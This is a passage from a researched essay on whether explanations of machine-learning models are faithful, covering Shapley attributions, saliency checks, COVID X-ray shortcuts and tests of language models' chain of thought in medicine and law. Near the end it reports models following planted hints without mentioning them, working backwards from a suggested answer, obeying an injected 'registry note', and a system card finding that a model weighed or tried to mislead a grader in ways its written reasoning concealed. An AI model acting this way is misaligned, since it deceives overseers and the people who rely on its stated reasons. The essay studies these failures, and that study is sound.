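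Rudin's case is weakest for images and text. A rule about a single pixel means nothing, so an image model has to build its own features. Her answer is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head with the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and the throat with another sparrow's throat, then add up the weighted similarities for each species. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

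Models that match a new case to earlier ones are still only partly readable, because the network also learns what counts as similar. A radiologist could see that the network had matched a patch of lung with a patch from a tuberculosis patient, but not whether the match was based on the tissue or the contrast of the film. For text, the best models are now language models, and nobody can read their calculations at all.

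### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Rudin argues that there is probably a readable model as accurate as the best complex one, because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. If there are enough of them, some are probably simple. Statisticians call this variety of equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

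The effect is good news for someone who wants a readable model, but awkward for an expert who wants to check one. Suppose a lender's records contain two measures of debt, x₁ and x₂, which happen to be equal for every borrower. Then these three formulas always give the same prediction:

- 2x₁
- x₁ + x₂
- 3x₁ − x₂

An analyst would accept the first two models but reject the third, in which more debt of the second kind lowers the risk. All three are readable, so she knows exactly what each one does, but she could not determine which to prefer by testing them on these records.

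Chang and colleagues found something similar in real data on 6,172 defendants from Broward County. They trained several additive models to predict reoffending, and the better ones had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a range smaller than the variation between training runs. Race had almost no effect in one of these models and a strong effect in another. The curve for time spent in jail also varied, from flat in one model to steeply rising in another.

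These differences come from how each program learns. The program behind the model with almost no race effect adjusts whichever feature most improves its predictions at each step, so stronger features that are correlated with race can account for most of what race would have predicted. A program that adjusts the features in turn spreads the effect among them, including race. An expert who saw only the first model could correctly report that it makes little direct use of race, but its predictions would still be related to race through the correlated features.

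The method used to fit a model can also create patterns that look meaningful. In intensive care data, one of the additive models showed the risk of death rising with blood pressure but dipping near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which would lower the risk as in the asthma example. A smoother kind of model missed the dips. But when the researchers simulated outcomes that followed a smooth curve, the type of model that had shown the dips still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some dips that an expert would attribute to a change in treatment may therefore be artefacts.

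Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. This is a sensible way to build a model but a poor way to test one, because an expert who picks the most reasonable-looking of 20 equally accurate models already knows it will agree with her.

### How Shapley attributions work

The Shapley value is one of the most popular kinds of attribution for models that nobody can read. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. In a predictive model, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction.

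The method starts from the average prediction and reveals the person's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change when it is revealed. Since the change can depend on which features are already known, the method averages over every possible order. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, write the share of feature i as

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

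Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

With two features there are only two orders, so

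φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The pneumonia data has 46 features, so there are about 35 trillion sets S for each feature. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample or use the model's structure to speed up the calculation.

In an invented example, a model receives a patient's salt intake and blood pressure. Its risk score rises by 0.2 points for each unit of blood pressure and does not depend on salt intake. One patient's blood pressure is 20 units above average, so her score is 4 points above average. She eats a lot of salt, and people who eat that much have blood pressure 10 units above average.

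Scores are measured from the average, so v(∅) is 0. Once her blood pressure is known, the score is 4, whether or not her salt intake is known too. The average score when only her salt intake is known, v({salt}), is harder to calculate because the program has to fill in a blood pressure, and it can do that in several ways.

### When features are correlated

The simplest way is to vary the features independently. The program fills in the blood pressures of random people from the whole population, whatever their salt intake. The average of these blood pressures is the population average, so v({salt}) is 0. Salt gets ½ × 0 + ½ × (4 − 4) = 0 points, and blood pressure gets all 4.

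The program could instead fill in the blood pressures of people who eat as much salt as she does. These are 10 units above average, so v({salt}) is 2. Salt now gets ½ × 2 + ½ × (4 − 4) = 1 point, and blood pressure gets 3.

Heskes and colleagues propose a version that follows a causal diagram. The program calculates what the patient's blood pressure would be if someone set her salt intake to its actual value, an intervention Pearl writes as do(X). If salt raises blood pressure and nothing confounds the two, her blood pressure is again 10 units above average. If the two are correlated only because a third factor affects both, setting her salt intake would not change her blood pressure, and v({salt}) is 0 again.

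| How the program fills in blood pressure | Points for salt | Points for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of salt | 0 | 4 |
| Jointly with salt | 1 | 3 |
| Causal diagram: salt raises blood pressure | 1 | 3 |
| Causal diagram: a third factor affects both | 0 | 4 |

Some researchers always reveal causes before their effects. If salt raises blood pressure, this gives 2 points to each.

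The model and the patient are the same in every row. The joint version gives salt a point, even though changing the salt entry would never change the model's score. An expert who wants to know what the model relies on should therefore prefer the independent version. With the joint version, a cardiologist who believes that salt matters might wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

The independent version can combine one person's values with another's in ways that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A model's predictions for such people may not mean much. Heskes and colleagues also criticize it for ignoring root causes, such as genes, that affect the prediction only through other features.

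A model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., illustrates the difference. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Both figures are low for October and high for December. The independent version attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal version divided the credit between season and temperature, and did so differently for each day. Someone planning next year's repairs may find the causal version more useful, since she knows the season in advance.

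But the causal version needs a diagram from people, who have to say which features come first and whether correlated features influence each other or share a cause. If an expert supplies the diagram and then finds that the explanation fits her view of the causes, some of that agreement comes from her own diagram. The same problem arises with the bank that built its model so that risk could never fall as debt rose.

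### Testing whether attributions are faithful

The best-known tests of attributions date from 2018 to 2022. One of the simplest is to break the model and check whether the attributions change.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, until nothing it had learned remained. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM still produced practically the same maps as before. GradCAM passed the test because its maps changed, and so did a plain gradient map, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

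In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

The attribution maps looked convincing because they followed the outlines of objects. A simple edge-detection program, with no network or training data, produced very similar pictures. A radiologist who saw such a map of an X-ray would see sensible outlines around the heart and lungs whatever the network had learned, so the map would not help her tell a good model from a bad one.

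Some methods were harder to judge. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients while the image fades in from a blank. After the researchers randomised several of the model's layers, people could still make out a bird in the picture the method produced. But the ranking of the pixels, from those counting most against the answer to those counting most for it, had changed almost completely, which someone looking at the picture would have missed.

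Later studies have reused the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) examined eight methods and found that those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. It also warned that the result depends on how researchers randomise the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image model designed to be readable. Randomising the weights changed the model's maps a great deal, which the paper took as a sign that they highlight what the model sees. That conclusion is too generous, because passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map could still highlight the wrong places.

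Even a faithful saliency map can show which parts of an image a network uses without showing how it uses them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky, for which the map of the evidence for "husky" looked essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "flute". If a map highlights the lungs on a chest X-ray, a radiologist still doesn't know whether the network is responding to disease or to the sharpness of the picture.

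### When explanations disagree

Researchers can also apply several methods to the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools, and 21 of them had often run into disagreements between explanations. One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

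The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, work with any type of model. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for slightly altered copies of a case. The other four use gradients. One measure of agreement was the overlap between the top features of explanations A and B:

|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

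This measure can make agreement look better than it is. One data set, about defendants with COMPAS scores, had only seven features, and the researchers used the top five. Any two sets of five features from the seven share at least three, so the overlap can't fall below 60%.

Comparing the full rankings reveals more. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple cases, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Explanations agreed less for a model that sorted news stories by topic, where most pairs had fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on the size of the regions being ranked. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 for large patches, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 for single pixels.

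Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. Suppose a lender's risk score is

10 × (missed payments) + 1 × (debt in thousands)

and an applicant has no missed payments and a debt of 20,000. The gradient is 10 for missed payments and 1 for debt, because one missed payment would change the score much more than another thousand of debt. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives 0 for missed payments and 20 for debt, because the whole score comes from the debt. Both answers are correct. The applicant who wants to know why she was refused needs the second, and a bank that wants to know what to watch for in future needs the first.

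This probably explains part of what Krishna and colleagues found, since the methods that use plain gradients agreed with each other, as did those that multiply by the input. But data scientists often don't seem to choose between methods based on such differences. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict, 86% of the answers either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the practitioner didn't know. An expert who receives one explanation should ask who chose the method and whether they tried others first.

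*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare the expert some confusion, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are right, because two methods can make the same mistake.

A more serious problem is deliberate concealment. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer can hide a model's reliance on race from both methods. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept a harmless-looking attribution from a lender as proof that its model doesn't discriminate. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025 (*SHLIME*).

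Some newer tools don't divide credit among a model's inputs. CHAI used one on brain scans that picks out part of the image, and anyone with access to the model can confirm the result by running the model on that part. By contrast, CHAI says that attributions from SHAP and LIME should not be read causally, even as statements about the model. It also says that brain-imaging models rely on eyes and skulls so commonly that developers now often remove both from the scans before training.

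### COVID-19 detectors that read the markers

Despite these problems, attributions have helped researchers find real faults. In 2020 many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt one such model to find out what it had learned.

Like the earlier teams, they took the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. The 408 positive images came from a public collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital's collection of 112,120 X-rays. Any difference between the two collections, however trivial, would therefore separate infected patients from uninfected ones almost perfectly.

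The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it did not help either. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which seemed better matched, did badly on the original collections.

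Saliency maps suggested a reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right, none of which radiologists normally check for signs of COVID-19. The style of the letters differed between the two collections.

As well as using the maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on one positive and one negative X-ray and ran the network again. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect than the letters. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds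 by about 700.

The swap is much stronger evidence than a map. The researchers used the map to form a suspicion and the swap to test it directly on the model, without assuming how to divide up credit. The radiologists' knowledge also mattered, because someone who couldn't read a chest X-ray might have thought the diaphragm was a reasonable place to look.

The swap could only test features that someone had already thought of. To search more widely, DeGrave and colleagues trained another pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also often added or removed letters and changed the borders. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray had passed through the body from the front or the back, in images from hospitals outside their training data. Shortcuts based on these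 clues could therefore survive a test on outside data. The researchers concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

Other researchers have since developed a way to check data for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative X-rays, the shortcut is present. Both shortcuts were found in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither was found in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test covers only shortcuts that someone has built a detector for. One of the three collections comes from the same Spanish project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues with positive images, and they found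 many shortcuts after combining those images with negatives from elsewhere.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason that a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, still praises COVID-19 models for their "excellent interpretability" because their maps highlight lesions, and says that this gives clinicians reliable support.

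### Human rights cases and the word "represented"

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states. Researchers have trained models to predict from the facts of a case whether the court found a violation. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) worked with a specialist on the court to find out what such models rely on.

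The word "represented" was a useful clue that a case was labelled "no violation". About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. The court never considered whether these applicants' rights had been violated, but the data set labelled all of these cases "no violation". In nearly all of them, the facts began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information was in another section, which the data set left out. Paragraph numbers were another clue, because the facts started earlier in inadmissible cases and so had lower numbers. A model could therefore recognise many of the "no violation" cases without reading anything about what had happened to the applicant.

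The length of the text and the identity of the state also helped predict the outcome, though no judge should decide against an applicant because the description of the facts is short.

A lawyer who saw "represented" highlighted in a single case might not have suspected it, since having a lawyer could plausibly help an applicant win. To see the problem, she would have had to know how the court lays out its documents and how the researchers had cut them up. The team found the word using very small decision trees rather than attributions. They trained the trees to predict outcomes from words and short phrases, removed the words the trees had used, and repeated the process. The specialist then sorted the resulting list into legally relevant words and distractions, which took her much less time than marking up hundreds of cases would have.

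The team deleted the paragraph numbers and then retrained the network to ignore the other distractions, such as the identity of the state. During training, a second component was trained to recover these distractions from the network's internal representation of the text. The network learned to predict the outcome while making the second component fail.

Santosh and colleagues tested whether this had worked by comparing the passages that most influenced each model with passages that legal experts had marked as relevant. They used 50 newly marked cases and 50 from earlier research. On all four prediction tasks, the retrained models matched the experts better than models trained only to predict.

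This is encouraging, but Santosh and colleagues measured influence with integrated gradients, a method that still produced a map with a recognisable bird when the network was partly randomised. They themselves call the reliability of such methods an open problem. They could have tested the influence of the word "represented" more directly by deleting the standard sentence from a case and running the model again, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters.

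The wording of the statement of facts may also reflect the outcome, because court staff write it during the proceedings and don't finalise it until the court has reached its decision. No list of distracting words would fix this. A lawyer deciding whether to bring a case has only documents from before the judgment, and earlier research found that predicting from those is harder. A model could therefore rely on the same passages she would have marked and still predict less accurately for her than it did in the tests.

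## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows why it answered

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. But the researchers had also traced the calculation inside the model. Instead of carrying, one part of the network had worked out roughly how big the sum was, while another had found the last digit, as if from a memorised table.

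*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes Claude's explanation of how it added among many cases in which a model's stated reasons differ from what produced its answer. Claude gave a good account of how people add, which it had presumably picked up from human writing, separately from learning to add. A language model trained on medical textbooks can likewise give textbook reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, whatever led it to that diagnosis.

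Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an attribution, this text can be part of the calculation, because a model writes a small piece at a time and uses everything it has written so far to choose the next piece. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in a single step may need to write down the intermediate results, and an error in one of them will make the answer wrong. If the model could have answered without the written steps, they may have no effect on the answer.

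Written reasoning could therefore be faithful, but researchers have to test whether it is. Barez and colleagues require the steps to affect the answer and to include every major factor behind it, though not every internal calculation. Many researchers assume that written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought, and found that 217 made claims that would fail if the written reasoning were not a true account of the model's reasoning. Of the 35 papers on medicine, 14 made such claims.

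### Removing the evidence

If a model gives a patient's rash as its reason for diagnosing measles, researchers can delete the rash from the case and ask again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model didn't need the rash.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and ran the model again each time.

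The models got between 86% and 92% of the original questions right. Removing the evidence for a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time for GPT-5, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini.

When the answer did change, it often improved. On the eight questions GPT-5 had got wrong, 31% of the removals led to the right answer, while only 5% led to a wrong answer on the questions it had got right. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence that the models' stated reasons were not driving their answers. But a model is probably unsure about the questions it gets wrong, so it might have switched answers if the researchers had just asked again. They don't report rerunning the questions with nothing removed as a comparison.

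Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions with six mostly small models. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. The score for a question is

(cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

The average score was 23.3%, so a typical explanation contained about one concept that the model needed and four that it didn't.

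Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times, which gives a rough idea of how often the answers change for no good reason. The last column of the table shows the share of rewordings that changed the answer.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
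| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, removing a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. So some of the answer changes that Bolla and colleagues count as evidence that a concept was necessary are probably noise. The comparison is imperfect because the rewordings sometimes lost information, as when a newborn's small jaw and cleft palate became "distinct facial features".

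Another problem with the study's main worked example is that it isn't clear what the researchers deleted. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts for this newborn, and the researchers classed three as necessary. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, are conclusions the model drew. The case as summarised mentions neither, although one of the answer options is a low level of parathyroid hormone.

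### When either finding would be enough

Even a clean deletion test can miss evidence that a model used. One question in the study by Afolabi and colleagues describes a six-month-old boy with light skin and silver hair who keeps getting bacterial infections. Some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The model has to choose among five conditions that weaken the immune system. The correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease.

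The model gave three reasons: the infections, the boy's colouring and the blood cells. The researchers blacked out the words "recurrent bacterial infections" but left the next sentence, which said he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Removing every mention of them wouldn't have mattered much either, since all five conditions cause infections.

His colouring and his blood cells are better clues. None of the other four conditions would explain silver hair, so a doctor could choose correctly from the hair alone. Suppose the blood cells alone would also be enough. If she uses both clues and someone deletes one, the other will still lead her to the same diagnosis. The deletion test would then show that none of her three reasons had made a difference, although she had reasoned as she should.

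A model might also remember the answer, because the MedQA questions have been public since 2021. Deleting one finding at a time can't distinguish this model from one that reasons like the doctor, but deleting both can:

| Deleted from the question | Model that uses both findings | Model that remembers the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Chediak-Higashi | Chediak-Higashi |
| Blood cells | Chediak-Higashi | Chediak-Higashi |
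| Both | A guess | Chediak-Higashi |

The Shapley formula also gives a sensible result. Let v be 1 if the model chooses Chediak-Higashi and 0 if it doesn't. For the model that uses both findings, v is 0 with neither finding and 1 with either or both. Each finding therefore gets

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

With five cited findings, this calculation needs 32 versions of each question, or 3,200 runs for 100 questions, which is affordable.

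Both medical studies acknowledge the problem. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound on how much the steps matter, and Bolla and colleagues suggest removing several concepts together in future work. The 10% and 23.3% figures estimate how often a model needed a stated reason, not how often it used one.

Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed a model's answer 21.2% of the time when the answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. They suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. That is possible, but redundant evidence may also explain the difference. An easy question usually contains several clues that each point to the right answer, so it can stay easy after one is removed. MiniMax-M2.5 changed its answer after only 3.5% of removals on easy questions, compared with 38% on hard ones. An unsure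 model will also change its answer for almost any reason. These figures therefore don't show that wrong answers come with more honest explanations.

A better test would remove all the cited evidence at once. It would also do the reverse, keeping the cited evidence and removing everything else. In *ERASER*, a set of tests for such explanations, researchers call these measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If f(x) is the model's prediction for the whole document x, and r is the set of passages it cites, they are

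comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero. Researchers can repeat both calculations with random passages of the same length to check that the model isn't just reacting to missing text.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) applied these measures to 250 protocols, which are plans for clinical trials. Two language models predicted whether each trial would be completed and quoted up to five pieces of evidence. For 37% of the protocols, one of the models, deepseek-v4-flash, gave exactly the same probability after the researchers removed all the evidence it had cited. Redundancy among the cited passages can't explain this, because they were all removed, but other parts of a long protocol may have repeated the same facts. Models also tend to give round numbers, which can hide a small change.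 In addition, 16–19% of the two models' quotations weren't in the protocol, an error a doctor could catch with a text search.

Replacing evidence may work better than deleting it. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may change its answer after a deletion only because the edited text is unlike its usual input. If the question instead gives the boy brown hair and normal blood cells, it still reads naturally, but Chediak-Higashi is no longer a good answer. A model that still chooses it is relying on something other than the hair and blood cell evidence.

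### Planting a hint

Deletion tests examine the reasons that a model gives. To find out whether it leaves any out, researchers can plant one. Afolabi and colleagues ran the same 100 questions again with an extra line that named a particular option as the correct answer. When the line named a wrong option, the models usually chose it:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
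|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following a hint can be reasonable, since the user may know the answer. The problem is that GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of its explanations, but chose the wrong option 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions. They had also asked for explanations of only two to four sentences.

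Doctors often hint at a diagnosis when they consult a language model. Suppose a doctor describes a breathless patient and adds that it looks like heart failure. The model agrees and lists the swollen ankles and the crackles in the lungs. She may count this as a second opinion, although the model is mostly repeating her own. An X-ray model that recognises illness from the wires another doctor ordered similarly relies on that doctor's judgement.

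Afolabi and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards option B by showing them three example questions in which B was always correct. The models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases. In 2023 a similar trick had cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. The newer models may be harder to mislead in this way, or the questions may have been too easy for them.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, seem to mention hints more often than ordinary models do. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned them 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, 7%. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model's draft reasoning may be more faithful than the explanation in its final answer. If so, the short explanations that doctors usually see may be less reliable than the drafts. Reasoning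 models can still give badly wrong accounts of how they reached an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which they denied that a question contained a hint while using it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers infer too much from these tests. An explanation can omit the hint and still be right about the other things that mattered, which makes it incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their experiments with three small models, the reasoning didn't mention the hint for at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option. But when they replaced that reasoning with three dots, many of the answers changed, up to 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had affected them.

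They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a hint that a patient has an infection might lead the model to write more about the fever, which might then lead it to diagnose an infection. The sentences about fever would be real steps toward the answer, but a doctor reading them wouldn't know why the model had focused on fever.

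Zaman and Srivastava then generated many explanations for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one of the models had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Any single explanation could still be unlikely to mention it. If each had a one-in-eight chance, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 88% of the time (1 − 0.875¹⁶). When the hint was hidden in formatting or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

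Leaving out a hint doesn't make every stated reason false. But a doctor usually reads one explanation, not 16, and if it omits the factor that decided the answer, she can't check that factor against what she knows.

### Whether a verdict depends on the law it cites

Lawyers care even more than doctors about stated reasons, because a court's decision is supposed to follow from the law it cites. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether this is true of language models' verdicts. They asked seven openly available models to decide cases and name the law or other authority behind each decision, then changed the authority while keeping the facts the same.

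In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and Article 3 forbids torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the law should find a violation when asked about Article 8, but not when asked about Article 3.

The prompt told the models to name an authority, and they named the right one in 67–100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed much less often when the researchers changed that authority. On the human rights cases and a set of US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed 30–77% of the time, depending on the model and the test. On confidentiality agreements, where the researchers changed the contractual obligation instead, it changed 43–50% of the time.

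An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. For the confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked separately at cases in which the right answer was different. The models changed their answers in only 50–67% of these, and the percentages are rough because there were just 12 such cases for each model. Rewording a human rights question without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of the verdicts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the law is noise, as in the medical studies.

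The opposite result would also have been hard to interpret, because replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question as well as the authority. A model could answer differently because "torture" sounds more serious than "private life", without applying the legal test for either.

In another experiment, the models read an excerpt from an American judgment and chose which of five legal rulings belonged in it. The researchers replaced the name of the precedent cited in the excerpt with the made-up name "Doe v. Roe". This changed the choice in at most 22% of cases, and for one model it never did. A good lawyer might not have changed her answer either, because the name is redundant when the rest of the excerpt makes it clear what the precedent was about, as it often does. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell a redundant citation from one that the model ignored.

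They also hid a fake "registry note" in the facts of human rights cases, with an instruction to find a violation. The five models they tested gave that verdict 73–96% of the time, but the models would have found a violation in many of these cases without the note. The share of verdicts the note changed, 18–41%, is a fairer measure of its effect and is still far too high for a court.

### Looking inside the model

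In all these tests, researchers change the text and observe the answer. With access to the network itself, they can look for reasons that the model never writes down.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is high, and her liver tests are slightly abnormal. The researchers asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if they could choose only one. The model suggested problems with her vision.

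This is a good question because the case suggests pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. Neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned the disease. To find out whether the model had used this diagnosis, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the network that was easier to interpret, made up of millions of "features" that each tend to become active for a particular concept. They traced which features had influenced which others. The patient's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other signs, including visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active but had less influence on the answer.

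The researchers tested this account by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features in the model. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia became less active, and the model then suggested asking about loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This test provides the same kind of evidence as swapping the letters on an X-ray, except that the researchers changed the network's internal activity rather than the picture. The example also shows that a model can have a good reason that it doesn't state.

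In another example, the unstated reason for the model's answer was bad. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by five, and added that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine unaided, but it wrote out steps that gave the cosine as 0.8 and the answer as 4. Internally, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by five to get 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the steps led to that one instead.

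The method has serious limits. The substitute only approximates the network, so it can be wrong in the way Rudin warned about. It doesn't explain what determines which parts of the text the model attends to, so the researchers could see that the model had used the suggested answer but not why. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and in the cosine example they had a good idea what to look for. An explanation for one patient's prompt may not apply to the next patient's. Hospitals usually can't use the method themselves, because the companies behind the leading commercial models don't give customers access to the network.

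Faster methods give less detail. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps roughly where five models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. Llama 3.3-70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Such a map may help researchers decide where to look, but a doctor can't use it to find out why the model suggested a particular drug.

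AI companies now use internal readings to check new models, and publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared in June. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), it covers training exercises in coding that gave the model good opportunities to cheat an automated grader. In about 24% of these episodes, internal readings suggested that the model was taking the grader into account, but its written reasoning almost never mentioned this. In ordinary use, the figure was about 3%. Anthropic had looked for similar unspoken signs in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov describes a case in which these signs revealed an attempt to mislead a grader.

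These results come from software tasks, not medicine or law. But the main effect in the coding exercises was on how the model presented its work, such as whether it added caveats, and the code itself changed much less. This may matter to a doctor who is reassured by a model's cautious explanation, because training can reward a model for sounding cautious.

### Scoring reasons against experts' criteria

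It is much easier to measure whether a model's written reasons are ones an expert would give. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) automates this for seven tasks, three of them medical. For each task, the researchers had an AI system search the literature for criteria that experts use, then asked experts to correct the list. One criterion for predicting sepsis is that people over 65 are at greater risk.

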